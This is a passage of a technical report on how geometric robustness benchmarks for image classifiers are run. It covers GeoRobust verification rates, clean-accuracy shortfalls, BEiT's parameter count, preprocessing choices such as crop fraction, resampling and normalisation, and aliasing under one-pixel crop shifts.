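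Training is a serious alternative explanation. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet34.a2_in1k* compares dozens of ResNets in TIMM, each with a suffix in its name that identifies the training recipe. The weights Wang and colleagues loaded were probably those labelled "a1" for ResNet-50, "a1h" for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, and "racm" for Wide ResNet-50. If so, the deep and wide networks differ in recipe as well as shape. The card lists versions of ResNet-50 with clean accuracies from 76.13% to 81.18% on 224-pixel inputs, all with 25.6 million parameters. Training can affect robustness even more. Engstrom and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on their grid by 21 points through training alone, several times the difference between the deep and wide networks here.

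### Images that survive the attack but fail verification

GeoRobust does not verify an image that survives the attack if the image's lowest observed margin is smaller than the amount GeoRobust subtracts for the steepest slope and the size of the box. It verified between 81% and 92% of the surviving images for fourteen of the models, and a far smaller share for the other four (author's arithmetic).

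| Model | Under attack | Verified | Share of survivors verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.0 | 31.12 | 58% |
| PiT | 36.6 | 20.0 | 55% |
| XCiT | 40.4 | 20.6 | 51% |
| Swin | 34.6 | 13.2 | 38% |

The low number of queries may explain ResNet-50's result, but not those of PiT, XCiT and Swin. GeoRobust made 1,538, 1,497 and 1,292 queries per image on these models, which is normal for this benchmark. High output scores in general can't be the cause either, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would also multiply its margins and slopes by ten, and the same images would pass.

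Steep slopes relative to the margin are a more likely cause. In an invented example, the lowest margin is 0.6 and its box has size 0.5. If the steepest slope is 1.0, GeoRobust subtracts 0.5 from the margin and verifies the image. If it finds a slope of 1.5 anywhere else in the set, it subtracts 0.75 and the image fails, although the lowest margin is still 0.6. A model whose output occasionally changes abruptly could therefore fail verification on many images that it never misclassifies. Boxes that were still large when the search ended would have the same effect.

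Patches alone do not explain the four models' results. A small shift changes the contents of every patch, but the ViT with the largest patches still had 81% of its surviving images verified. No model lies between 58% and 81%. A gradual difference between architectures would more likely have put some models in that range, so the four models may have had different settings, such as other units for the slopes, though this is only a suspicion. Publishing the steepest slope and the final box size for each image would show which cause is right.

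Rankings by verified accuracy are therefore unreliable for these four models. Swin beat the ViT with 32-pixel patches by 11.2 points under attack but trailed it by 5.8 points in verified accuracy. XCiT likewise beat Mixer under attack, 40.4% to 27.2%, but trailed it in verified accuracy, 20.6% to 23.4%. Accuracy under attack is a better basis for comparison because it counts observed failures, but the comparison is fair only if the search was about equally thorough for every model.

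It is hard to say how much unequal searches affect the rest of the attack column. Models on which GeoRobust made more queries tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.54 even without ResNet-50 (author's arithmetic). More queries can find more failures, but the number of boxes GeoRobust divides also depends on the model, so fragility itself might lead to more queries. The extra queries probably don't explain much, because about 1,300 were enough to match a grid of 100,000 on ResNet-50, and the other seventeen models all had roughly that many or more.

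### BEiT and adversarial training

BEiT's lead over ViT is one of the firmest results in the benchmark. With the same patch size, BEiT led under attack by 15.2 points in the smaller version and 16.4 in the large one. It led by about 18 points in the verified column in both versions, while clean accuracy differed by only 2.4 and 2.2 points. None of this is likely to be sampling error. Large BEiT's first place among the eighteen also looks secure, since it is 9.2 points above the next model, but the smaller BEiT's second place doesn't look secure because ResNet-101 is only 2.2 points behind.

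The explanation is less certain. In BEiT's pretraining, the network is given an image with some patches hidden and is trained to predict their contents from the visible patches on all sides. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help a network learn geometric information. However, an ordinary ViT also lets every patch draw on every other patch, so BEiT differs in its training task, not in the direction in which information flows.

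BEiT and ViT also differ in other details of their design and training. More pretraining data is probably not the full explanation, since Swin was probably also pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet and scored only 34.6%. To test the effect of hidden patches, someone would have to train the same network with and without them and keep everything else fixed.

The benchmark includes only one pair of models for judging adversarial training. Inception v3 scored 28.2% under attack and 24.2% verified, and its adversarially trained version scored 30.6% and 27.0%. The improvement of 2.4 points under attack has a 95% range from about −3 to 8 points, treating the samples as separate (author's arithmetic). The claim that adversarial training "does not significantly improve" robustness is therefore accurate, but the result doesn't rule out a useful gain. The result agrees with what Engstrom and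 colleagues found on smaller images.

### Clean accuracies that are too low

TIMM's developers publish the clean accuracy of their weights, which makes it possible to check whether the benchmark's models were working properly. According to OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a copy of the developers' notes, the published figures use all 50,000 validation images, so their sampling error is small. The next table compares the benchmark's results with the published values for the weights it most likely used. The published ResNet figures come from Hugging Face, and those for ViT and Swin come from Hugging Face's *Searching for better (Full) ImageNet ViT Baselines*. The author calculated the last two columns, the second of which gives the difference that chance alone would rarely exceed with 500 images.

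| Model | Published | Benchmark | Difference | 95% range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 75.16 | 64.4 | −10.8 | ±3.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.38 | 78.4 | −2.0 | ±3.5 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.45 | 81.6 | +0.2 | ±3.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.93 | 80.0 | −1.9 | ±3.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.80 | 79.4 | −3.4 | ±3.3 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 84.53 | 81.4 | −3.1 | ±3.2 |
| Swin | 85.27 | 80.2 | −5.1 | ±3.1 |

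The benchmark's accuracy for ResNet-34 is plainly too low for these weights. Other weights don't explain this well, because the lowest accuracy on the model card for any ResNet-34 is 70.56%, with inputs of only 160 pixels, which is still above the 95% range for the benchmark's figure (60.2% to 68.6%). A difficult set of 500 images can't be the main reason either, since it should have lowered the other ResNets' accuracies by a similar amount.

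Unsuitable preprocessing is an obvious possible cause, since it can lower accuracy even on untransformed images and affects some models more than others. Swin's shortfall is also larger than chance would normally produce. The smaller shortfalls could come from a slightly difficult sample, a shared preprocessing error or both.

The TSS networks for ImageNet, which Wang and colleagues could not reload properly, had even larger shortfalls. The one for rotation scored 20.8% on clean images instead of the reported 46.2%, and the one for scaling scored 26.6% instead of 50.8%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team's figures were within 1.4 points of the reported ones. This makes an error in the ImageNet pipeline more plausible, though it doesn't prove that the benchmark has the same fault.

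ResNet-34 matters for the claim about size because it is one of the smallest models and has by far the lowest accuracy under attack. Without it, the rank correlation between size and accuracy under attack falls from 0.23 to 0.11, and the correlation between size and verified accuracy falls from 0.09 to −0.05. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack falls only from 0.80 to 0.77 (author's arithmetic).

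Hugging Face's *timm documentation* points to validation results for every pretrained model in the library, so anyone who knows which weights the benchmark used can check the other eleven rows the same way.

### BEiT's missing parameters

The benchmark's parameter counts for the seven models in the last table are within about a million of the published ones, but its count for BEiT does not match. The benchmark gives BEiT 65 million parameters, while MMPretrain's *Model Zoo Summary*, a list of models in another library, gives 86.53 million for the same size of BEiT. The higher figure is almost exactly the parameter count of the ViT with 16-pixel patches.

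The missing weights probably belong to BEiT's twelve attention layers, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Each layer first multiplies a patch's 768 values by a 768 × 2,304 matrix. These matrices hold 21.2 million weights in total, and subtracting them from 86.5 million leaves 65.3 million (author's arithmetic). A Hugging Face listing of models converted from TIMM also gives 65.1 million for a BEiT of this size, which suggests that some automatic counting tools skip these matrices.

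The same omission would affect the large BEiT, which has 24 layers of 1,024 values. Adding the missing 75.5 million weights to the printed 230 million gives about 305 million, close to the large ViT's 300 million. With the corrected counts, BEiT and ViT are about the same size in both versions, so the comparison between them is fairer than it looks in the table.

The two corrections also slightly strengthen the claim about size, because BEiT is both robust and larger than it appeared. The rank correlation with size rises to 0.29 for accuracy under attack and 0.17 for verified accuracy. Leaving out ResNet-34 as well lowers them to 0.18 and 0.04 (author's arithmetic).

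### Repeating the benchmark

The GeoRobust README names TIMM version 0.5.4 and a script, *benchmarking_imagenet.sh*, that reruns the benchmark, but it doesn't list the individual weights, the images or the normalisation. The weights identified above are therefore inferred from the library version, the parameter counts and the published accuracies, and the preprocessing error is still only suspected.

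Anyone repeating the benchmark should record the exact name of each set of weights, since one architecture can have many. They should also record the input size, because a shift of 22.4 pixels is 10% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 7.5% of the width of the 299-pixel images that Inception v3 normally takes. Before starting the search, they should measure clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. This check needs one prediction per image and would have revealed the problem with ResNet-34 immediately.

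ResNet-50 should be rerun with the same α and number of rounds as the other models. Saving the result for each image, including the worst transformation found, would allow paired comparisons and tests of one model's worst transformations on another. If a model's accuracy under attack fell a lot after these extra tries, that would show the original search had been too weak.

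## How input preprocessing changes the score

Wang and colleagues reloaded the TSS networks for ImageNet but got only about half the clean accuracy that Li and colleagues had reported, so they dropped the comparison. They were right to, because the results would have seemed to contradict the certificates even if both methods worked correctly. Li and colleagues had verified 30.4% of images for rotations of up to 30°, but a search on the faulty copy of the rotation network could have given a score of at most 20.8%, the copy's clean accuracy.

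The cause is still unknown. Preprocessing is a plausible one, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks reloaded correctly, and images in those datasets already match the network's input size, whereas ImageNet photographs must first be resized and cropped. But wrongly loaded weights could produce the same symptom. In either case, checking clean accuracy before the search begins reveals a fault this large.

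### Input size and crop fraction

The crop fraction is the side length of the central crop divided by the length of the photograph's shorter side after resizing. Resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels and then taking a 224-pixel crop gives a crop fraction of 0.875.

TIMM stores the crop fraction, input size, resampling method and normalisation constants with each set of weights. The table gives settings for four model families, taken from PyTorch's documentation, TIMM configuration files and the list in Hugging Face's *Results*. A dash marks a setting that the list leaves out.

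| Weights | Input size | Crop fraction | Resampling | Mean, standard deviation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 224 | 0.875 | bilinear | ImageNet values | PyTorch |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 224 | 0.966 | bilinear | ImageNet values | PyTorch |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 224 | 0.9 | bicubic | 0.5, 0.5 | Hugging Face |
| The same, larger input | 384 | 1.0 | bicubic | 0.5, 0.5 | Hugging Face |
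| The same, "MIIL" weights | 224 | 0.875 | bilinear | 0, 1 | Hugging Face |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 300 | – | bicubic | – | Hugging Face |
| EfficientNet-B3a | 320 | 1.0 | bicubic | – | Hugging Face |
| RegNet | 224 | – | bicubic | – | Hugging Face |

The three ViT rows describe the same architecture, but each has different settings, so an evaluator has to look up the settings for the exact weights being tested. TIMM can also build the matching preprocessing from the stored settings, and a model card on Hugging Face shows the two lines of code that do this.

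The crop fraction affects how large an object is in the input. The newer ResNet-50 weights use a resize to 232 pixels, which *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also treats as the standard evaluation for this network. An object in that input is 9.4% smaller than after a resize to 256. The margin around the crop shrinks from 16 pixels on each side to 4 (author's arithmetic). With a crop fraction of 1, there is no margin along the shorter side, so the crop cannot shift in that direction.

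### Objects are larger in training than in testing

During training, software usually cuts a random part out of each photograph and resizes it to the input size. The standard method takes between about 8% and 100% of the area. Let c be the side of this training crop as a share of the photograph's side. For a square photograph and the older ResNet-50 settings,

$$\frac{\text{object size in testing}}{\text{object size in training}} = c\cdot\frac{256}{224}.$$

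If the training crop covers 80% of the photograph's width (c = 0.8), an animal that spans half the photograph is 140 pixels wide in training and 128 in testing. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated that objects in testing are on average about 80% of their training size, and in extreme cases only a third.

They then trained ResNet-50 networks at several input sizes and tested each network at several other sizes, measuring accuracy in per cent. They enlarged the resized image in proportion to the crop, so every test used the same part of the photograph.

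| Tested at | Trained at 128 | Trained at 160 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 69.6 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 65.8 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

Every network did best when tested on images larger than those it was trained on. At a test size of 224 pixels, the network trained at 160 pixels did slightly better than the one trained at 224. The network trained at 224 scored only 29.4% when tested at 64 pixels.

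Input size affects the network's final averaging step as well as the size of objects. Near its end, a ResNet-50 averages its intermediate results over a grid of 7 × 7 cells for a 224-pixel input, 14 × 14 for 448 pixels and 2 × 2 for 64. At 64 pixels, 29.8% of these averages are zero, compared with 0.5% at 224, so the final layer receives values unlike those it was trained on. When Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last layers for 384-pixel inputs, accuracy at that size rose from 77.7% to 79.0%, so part of the decline at large sizes comes from the averaging.

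Touvron and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger test images mainly to the random resizing in training. They tested this by training other networks on random crops of a fixed size. The best gain from a larger test size fell from 1.4 points to 0.6 when training at 224 pixels, and from 2.4 to 1.6 when training at 128. Random resizing clearly contributes, but about 40% to 70% of the gain remained without it (this report's calculation), so "mainly" seems too strong. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different test sizes.

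Accuracy also changes unevenly with size. When the size is varied one pixel at a time, accuracy jitters and drops at multiples of 32, where the grid changes, with a large drop just after 256. Touvron and colleagues therefore tested only multiples of 32. An evaluator who compares two nearby sizes could easily mistake one of these jumps for a difference in robustness.

These results are from 2019, and training recipes have changed since, but *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* still relies on the finding that accuracy peaks above the training size. The table also shows that getting the expected clean accuracy doesn't prove that the preprocessing is right, so the settings need checking too. The network trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at that size and 76.6% at 448, although every object was twice as large.

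A small error in the crop fraction probably can't explain the worst failures. Touvron and colleagues' network lost 11.6 points when the input shrank from 224 pixels to 128, about the same as ResNet-34's shortfall in the benchmark of eighteen models. The TSS networks lost more than twice as much. If preprocessing caused these failures, the error must have been larger than resizing to 232 pixels instead of 256, or of a different kind.

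### Why this interferes with a scaling test

A scaling test changes the size of objects in the input, as the crop fraction does. With the older ResNet-50 settings, scaling the content by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 has the same effect on object size as resizing the photograph's shorter side to between 230 and 282 pixels. With the newer settings, the range is 209 to 255 (author's arithmetic). An object at the largest scale under the newer settings is therefore slightly smaller than the same object untransformed under the older ones.

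The scaling range is also not centered on the average object size in training. If objects in the untransformed test image have 80% of their average training size, enlarging them by 10% brings them to 88%, and shrinking them by 10% takes them to 72%. A model may therefore withstand enlargement better than shrinking only because the standard crop makes objects smaller than in training. With a different crop fraction, the same model could be weaker against enlargement.

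Size changes of about 10% should have a modest effect on average accuracy. Going from 224 to 256 pixels, a 14% increase, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.0 point. Worst-case accuracy could change more, because an image fails if any size in the range causes an error, and scaling may do more harm when combined with a rotation.

An evaluator can separate the effect of preprocessing from a real difference in scale tolerance by first measuring accuracy over a wide range of sizes, such as half to twice the usual size. If two models' curves have the same shape but peak at different sizes, the models tolerate scaling equally well and differ only in where their preprocessing places them on the curve. A single test at ±10% can't separate the two effects.

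### Aspect ratio and resampling

Preprocessing has to make a rectangular photograph square. It can crop the photograph, squash it, or shrink it to fit and pad the rest, which is called letterboxing. Squashing a 500 × 375 photograph into a square turns a circle into an ellipse 25% narrower than it is tall.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared squashing with letterboxing on ultrasound images, and isolated the effect of preprocessing well by using the same images and trained models for both. The mean error in head circumference was 49.45 mm with squashing and 16.59 mm with letterboxing. Squashing made every measurement too small and increased the standard deviation between the five models from 0.57 mm to 12.03 mm. ImageNet accuracy would probably suffer less, because a distorted outline directly harms a measurement of size. Anyone who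 had tried only squashing would have attributed most of the 49 mm error to the ultrasound device.

In *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), a ResNet-18 recognised 58.72% of signs with direct resizing, but 33.99% when preprocessing used random resized crops and mirroring in training and a central crop in testing. Because preprocessing changed in both training and testing, the comparison doesn't show how much a mismatch between the two would lower accuracy. Random crops can cut off parts of a sign, and mirroring may turn it into a shape that isn't a sign.

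The resampling method, or kernel, determines which source pixels contribute to each output pixel. Bilinear sampling uses a 2 × 2 block, and bicubic sampling uses a 4 × 4 block with some negative weights, which keeps edges sharper. If the image shrinks to an eighth of its width, each output pixel covers an 8 × 8 block of source pixels. A bicubic kernel of fixed size reads only 16 of those 64 pixels, and a bilinear one reads 4. Skipping pixels can turn fine patterns in the source into false coarse ones. Antialiasing prevents this by widening the kernel as the image shrinks, or by blurring the image first.

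*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) documents how libraries differ in the way they resize images. Pillow, a common Python image library, widens its kernels, as does PyTorch when antialiasing is on. scikit-image blurs the image first, and OpenCV's bicubic method keeps its kernel at a fixed size. The setting "bicubic" in a configuration file can therefore produce different pixels in different programs.

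Shocher also found that halving an image's size twice does not generally give the same result as reducing it to a quarter in one step. Shocher reduced 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, both directly and in five steps, and compared a ResNet-18's predictions for the two versions. The predictions differed in 2.0% of cases with Pillow's Lanczos kernel, 16.7% with its bilinear kernel, 28.7% with OpenCV's bicubic method and 34.0% with scikit-image's cubic method.

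These percentages overstate the danger for ImageNet, because most ImageNet photographs are only a few hundred pixels wide and shrink much less than the images tested. The experiment had no labels, so it shows that predictions changed but not that accuracy fell. Random noise with the same average pixel difference often changed at least as many predictions, which suggests that the network is not especially sensitive to resizing. Still, a prediction that changes with how the image is resized has a small margin, and such images largely determine worst-case accuracy.

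### Normalisation constants and the colour of the border

The three pairs of normalisation constants in the settings table turn black and white into the following values (author's arithmetic).

| Mean, standard deviation | Black becomes | White becomes | Colour represented by zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet values, red channel | −2.12 | 2.25 | average red of the training images |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 1 | mid-grey |
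| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | black |

With ImageNet's constants, black becomes −2.04 in the green channel and −1.80 in the blue.

Normalising an image with the wrong constants changes its contrast. If a ViT that expects a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 receives an image normalised with ImageNet's values, the contrast is about 2.2 times too high. In the reverse case, it is less than half the correct level. Normalising twice is worse, and this can happen when a network contains its own normalisation layer. If an evaluator has already normalised the image with ImageNet's values, black becomes −11.4 in the red channel instead of −2.1 (author's arithmetic). An error like this could make a sound network look useless, though there is no evidence that it happened with the TSS networks.

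The normalisation constants also determine the border colour when the image is transformed after normalisation. Software that fills missing pixels with zeros then produces mid-grey borders for two of the ViTs in the settings table and black borders for the third. A 20° rotation leaves about 12% of the pixels in a square image with no source in the original (author's arithmetic), so supposedly identical tests differ visibly. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that the type of border can matter a great deal, since a model trained with black borders lost 19 points when tested with mirrored ones.

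Away from the border, bilinear sampling gives the same result whether an image is normalised before or after it is transformed, because the sampling weights add up to 1. An evaluator can therefore transform an image after normalisation and still get black borders by filling them with −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 in the red, green and blue channels instead of zero.

Wang and colleagues apply the transformation directly before the network, which leaves open whether the image has already been normalised. One of their proofs assumes pixel values between 0 and 1, as they are before normalisation, but only to simplify the argument. If the benchmark filled the empty borders with zeros after normalisation, the border colour differed between models, depending on how each one's inputs were normalised.

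### Transforming before or after the crop

If the transformation comes before the crop, real content from the rest of the photograph can fill the edges. After the crop, that content is gone, so the software has to fill the edges with artificial pixels. The earlier black-canvas experiment showed that results can depend strongly on what surrounds the photograph.

A resize to 256 pixels leaves too little room for most joint tests. A 224-pixel crop can turn by only about 8.9° inside a 256-pixel square before its corners stick out. For the transformation set of Wang and colleagues, take the worst case: a turn of 20°, a matrix scale of 1.1 and a shift of 22.4 pixels. The farthest source position along either axis is then

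$$1.1\times112\,(\cos 20^\circ+\sin 20^\circ)+22.4 \approx 180$$

pixels from the centre. The resized photograph would have to be about 361 pixels across, which means a crop fraction of 0.62 (author's arithmetic).

Such a test would need no artificial border, but it would have a different bias. Cropping to the middle 62% cuts off many objects, and a shift could more easily push the rest out of the frame. Resizing to 361 pixels would also make objects 41% larger than with the standard 256. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the usual crop and fill the edges with real content where it exists and artificial pixels elsewhere. The share of artificial pixels would then vary between photographs, because a wide photograph has spare content at the sides but little above and below.

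For ranges this large, transforming after the crop seems more practical, provided the evaluator states the fill and repeats the test with a different fill. For small shifts and slight rotations, transforming before the crop is better because it can avoid the need for any fill.

Moving the transformation to an earlier step also changes its units. If preprocessing resizes the shorter side of a photograph from 375 pixels to 256, a shift of 22.4 pixels in the final input corresponds to 32.8 pixels in the original. A rotation must come after any squashing, because squashing a rotated photograph distorts it differently at each angle, so the result is not a pure rotation of the squashed original.

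### Blur, and why to resample only once

Bilinear sampling blurs an image most when the shift is half a pixel. That shift multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every P pixels by cos(π/P), which is 0 when P is 2, 0.71 when P is 4, 0.92 when P is 8 and 0.98 when P is 16 (author's arithmetic). Fine texture such as fur therefore loses much more contrast than outlines do.

The loss builds up if software resamples repeatedly. Consider a thin bright line in one row of pixels, shifted by half a pixel twice:

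| Step | Brightness values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| After one half-pixel shift | 0, 50, 50, 0 |
| After a second | 25, 50, 25 |

Together, the two steps move the line by exactly one pixel, which a single shift would do without any blur. A program that rotates, then scales, then shifts an image, resampling each time, tests the model on a blurrier image than the transformation requires.

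The remedy is to combine the transformations before resampling the image. Adding a third row of 0, 0, 1 to each transformation's matrix makes the matrices square, so the program can multiply them and use the product to look up each output pixel once. The initial resize is harder to include because a large reduction needs antialiasing, which an ordinary bilinear lookup doesn't provide. A reasonable compromise is to do that resize separately and combine the transformations that follow it.

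The damage can be small with a better kernel and an image without very fine detail. Shocher removed the finest detail from a photograph, rotated it by 15°, shifted it by a fraction of a pixel and then reversed both movements with bicubic sampling. The typical error was 0.0042 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one step on a scale from 0 to 255 (author's arithmetic). An ordinary sharp photograph, which still has its finest detail, would probably lose more.

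Blur may also make the worst transformation harder to find. GeoRobust found the lowest margin slightly less reliably for translation alone than for other transformations, and Wang and colleagues suspect bilinear sampling is the reason. This is plausible because, if blur affects the margin, the margin can rise and fall with every pixel of movement, or about 45 times across the allowed range. Their grid of 5,000 shifts had one point about every 0.6 pixels along each axis (author's arithmetic), which is too coarse to track such changes and might be why random search found translation failures that the grid missed.

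An evaluator can compare shifts by whole pixels with shifts half a pixel longer, which also blur the image. If accuracy is clearly lower for the half-pixel shifts, the model is sensitive to blur as well as movement. All rotations except quarter-turns blur the image, so for those the evaluator can blur the untransformed image by a similar amount and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Each model's own preprocessing, or one pipeline for all

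Someone who compares several models can give each its own documented preprocessing or run them all through the same pipeline.

Testing each model with its own preprocessing reproduces the setup its developers used for their published measurements. The comparison then shows which model, used as intended, fails least often when the camera is crooked or the object is off-centre, but the winner may owe its lead to a larger input or a better crop fraction. The evaluator should specify shifts as a fraction of the width to keep the tests equivalent.

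A single pipeline gives every network the same region of the photograph at the same size, so differences in the input can't explain differences in the result. This suits a study of how networks respond to a given image, but it puts some models at a disadvantage. EfficientNet-B3 at 300 pixels and RegNet at 224 have almost the same clean accuracy in Hugging Face's list, 82.1% and 82.0%. A common input of 224 pixels would shrink EfficientNet's images to about three quarters of their usual size. The ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained at 384 pixels lost 3.0 points after a reduction of that proportion, so EfficientNet might well fall behind for a reason unrelated to rotation, translation or scaling. The common size can't simply be increased, because TIMM's configuration marks the input size of the ViTs as fixed.

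The choice of preprocessing can change the measured gap between two models. In the cuneiform experiment, the ResNet-18 scored 58.72% with direct resizing, and a network first trained on unlabelled images of signs scored 58.16%. With the cropping pipeline, the second network led by 6.9 points (author's arithmetic). Both results are correct, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of how useful the extra training was.

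A preprocessing pipeline shared across models should never include normalisation. The normalisation constants are part of each trained model, like its first-layer weights, and replacing them makes the model perform worse without making the comparison fairer.

A benchmark meant to help people choose a model should report its main result using each model's own preprocessing. A second run can then use the same region of each photograph for every model, resized to fit that model's input. If the ranking holds in both runs, differences in cropping probably aren't responsible for it. This isn't enough to support a claim about architectures, because a common pipeline can't remove differences in training.

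A list of settings is not enough to reproduce the pixels exactly. Release notes from 2026 for *PyTorch Image Models* (timm) on PyPI include fixes for image conversion errors in its dataset loader and for an outdated test size in exported models. An evaluator who needs to reproduce a particular failure should therefore record the library versions and save the transformed image as numbers just before it enters the network.

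## Shifting the crop by one pixel in seven models

Shifting a crop window by whole pixels requires no border fill or resampling, which are two of the main difficulties in preparing a test. Shifman and Weiss tested seven networks with such shifts. They were following up *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018), which showed that moving a photograph by a single pixel often changes a classifier's prediction.

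Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and compared the prediction with that for a square shifted diagonally by one pixel. The prediction changed for 6% of images with PyTorch's ResNet-50 and for 14% with Keras's ResNet-50. In another test, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. This changed 20% of the PyTorch model's predictions and 29% of the Keras model's.

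Shrinking the photographs exaggerates the problem because it makes their objects much smaller than those in the training images. When the embedded photograph nearly filled the frame, moving it by one pixel changed only about 10% of predictions. Enlarging it by one pixel had about the same effect.

### How subsampling breaks translation invariance

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If the object moves, the responses should move with it, and their average over all positions should stay the same. This works only if the network keeps the response at every position. To save computation, most networks keep only every second position at several stages, which is called subsampling. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel input to a 7 × 7 grid, a factor of 32 along each axis. Borders aside, its architecture therefore guarantees an unchanged average only for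 shifts by multiples of 32 pixels along both axes, or about one shift in a thousand (author's arithmetic).

Suppose a pattern causes a single response at position 4 in a row of seven, and the network keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The network discards the response. If the object moves one pixel to the left, the response falls on position 3 and the network keeps it. This effect is called aliasing, and it occurs because the responses contain finer detail than the remaining positions can represent.

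Blurring the responses before subsampling seems to solve the problem, but Azulay and Weiss give an example in which the problem returns one step later.

| Step | Pattern at position 4 | Pattern at position 3 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
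| Values below 5 set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 and 6 |

The last step represents the activation function, a nonlinear operation that networks apply after most layers. Because of this operation, networks with added blurring still changed about 15% of their predictions when Azulay and Weiss moved small embedded photographs by one pixel.

Training on random crops doesn't fully solve the problem either. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts almost never changed the prediction for images that closely resembled training images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network can do well in training without learning to handle other compositions.

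Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, removed aliasing from the activation functions as well. Their network, AFC, is a modified ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. The usual activation functions create arbitrarily fine detail, which no finite grid can represent. AFC instead uses a polynomial of degree 2, which at most doubles the highest frequency in the responses. AFC can therefore compute the polynomial on a temporarily finer grid, remove the new fine detail and return to the original grid without aliasing.

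### Labels under crop shifts

Besides AFC, Shifman and Weiss tested a ResNet-50, two sizes of ConvNeXt, a plain vision transformer, OpenCLIP (trained on two billion image-text pairs) and DINOv2 (trained on a large collection of unlabeled images). They randomly chose 1,000 ImageNet images from those whose object stays inside every 224-pixel crop of the 256-pixel image. The next table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label stays the same under every shift up to the stated size. There are no label results for the plain transformer.

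| Model | Clean accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 86.45 | 78.16 | 74.08 | 69.78 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 | 89.79 | 82.37 | 78.77 | 75.18 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 94.35 | 89.82 | 87.62 | 85.65 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 85.37 | 74.55 | 69.40 | 65.25 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 93.45 | 88.50 | 86.26 | 84.16 |
| AFC | 74.91 | 97.28 | 93.67 | 91.11 | 87.67 |

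OpenCLIP's clean accuracy comes from a vote among similar images instead of a linear classifier, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Shifman and Weiss probably averaged over several starting crops per image, because most of these percentages are not multiples of 0.1. If each of 1,000 images counted once, they all would be. The sampling error is then at most about ±2 points at one pixel and ±3 at nine, the error that 1,000 separate images would give. If the samples are treated as separate, AFC's lead over ConvNeXt-L is larger than chance would normally produce at one pixel but not at nine, and DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are indistinguishable at both (author's arithmetic).

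AFC is a modified version of ConvNeXt-T, so ConvNeXt-T is the best model to compare it with. AFC kept the same label on more images than ConvNeXt-T did, by 7.5 percentage points when the crop shifted one pixel and 12.5 points when it shifted nine. This is good evidence that removing aliasing helps with crop shifts, although the two networks' training may also have differed. The results for large-scale training are less consistent. DINOv2 did well, but OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50 despite training on two billion image-text pairs.

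Testing random shifts makes the problem look much smaller than testing every shift. ResNet-50's consistency under random shifts fell by about 3 points, from 94.50% for one-pixel shifts to 91.60% for shifts of up to nine pixels, while the share of images that kept their label under every shift fell by nearly 17 points.

### A stable label can be wrong

AFC has the most stable labels in the table but a lower clean accuracy than ConvNeXt-L, 74.91% against 83.47%. Its stable labels include many wrong ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, separate the possible outcomes when the same image is classified before and after a change:

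- correct both times
- correct, then wrong
- wrong, then correct
- wrong both times with the same label
- wrong both times with different labels

Consistency is the combined share of the first and fourth groups. Wei and colleagues studied image corruptions and photographs of screens and prints, but the same five groups apply to shifts. They note that the two accuracies and the share of changed labels determine the sizes of the five groups except for at most one unknown. Reporting accuracy after a random shift alongside consistency would therefore supply most of the information missing from consistency alone.

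If the clean accuracies and stability scores in the table describe the same images, AFC's worst-case accuracy at one pixel is at most 74.91%. ConvNeXt-L's is at least 77.82%, because at most 16.53% of its images are misclassified and 5.65% are unstable. So although ConvNeXt-L is less stable than AFC, it classifies more images correctly under every one-pixel shift (author's arithmetic).

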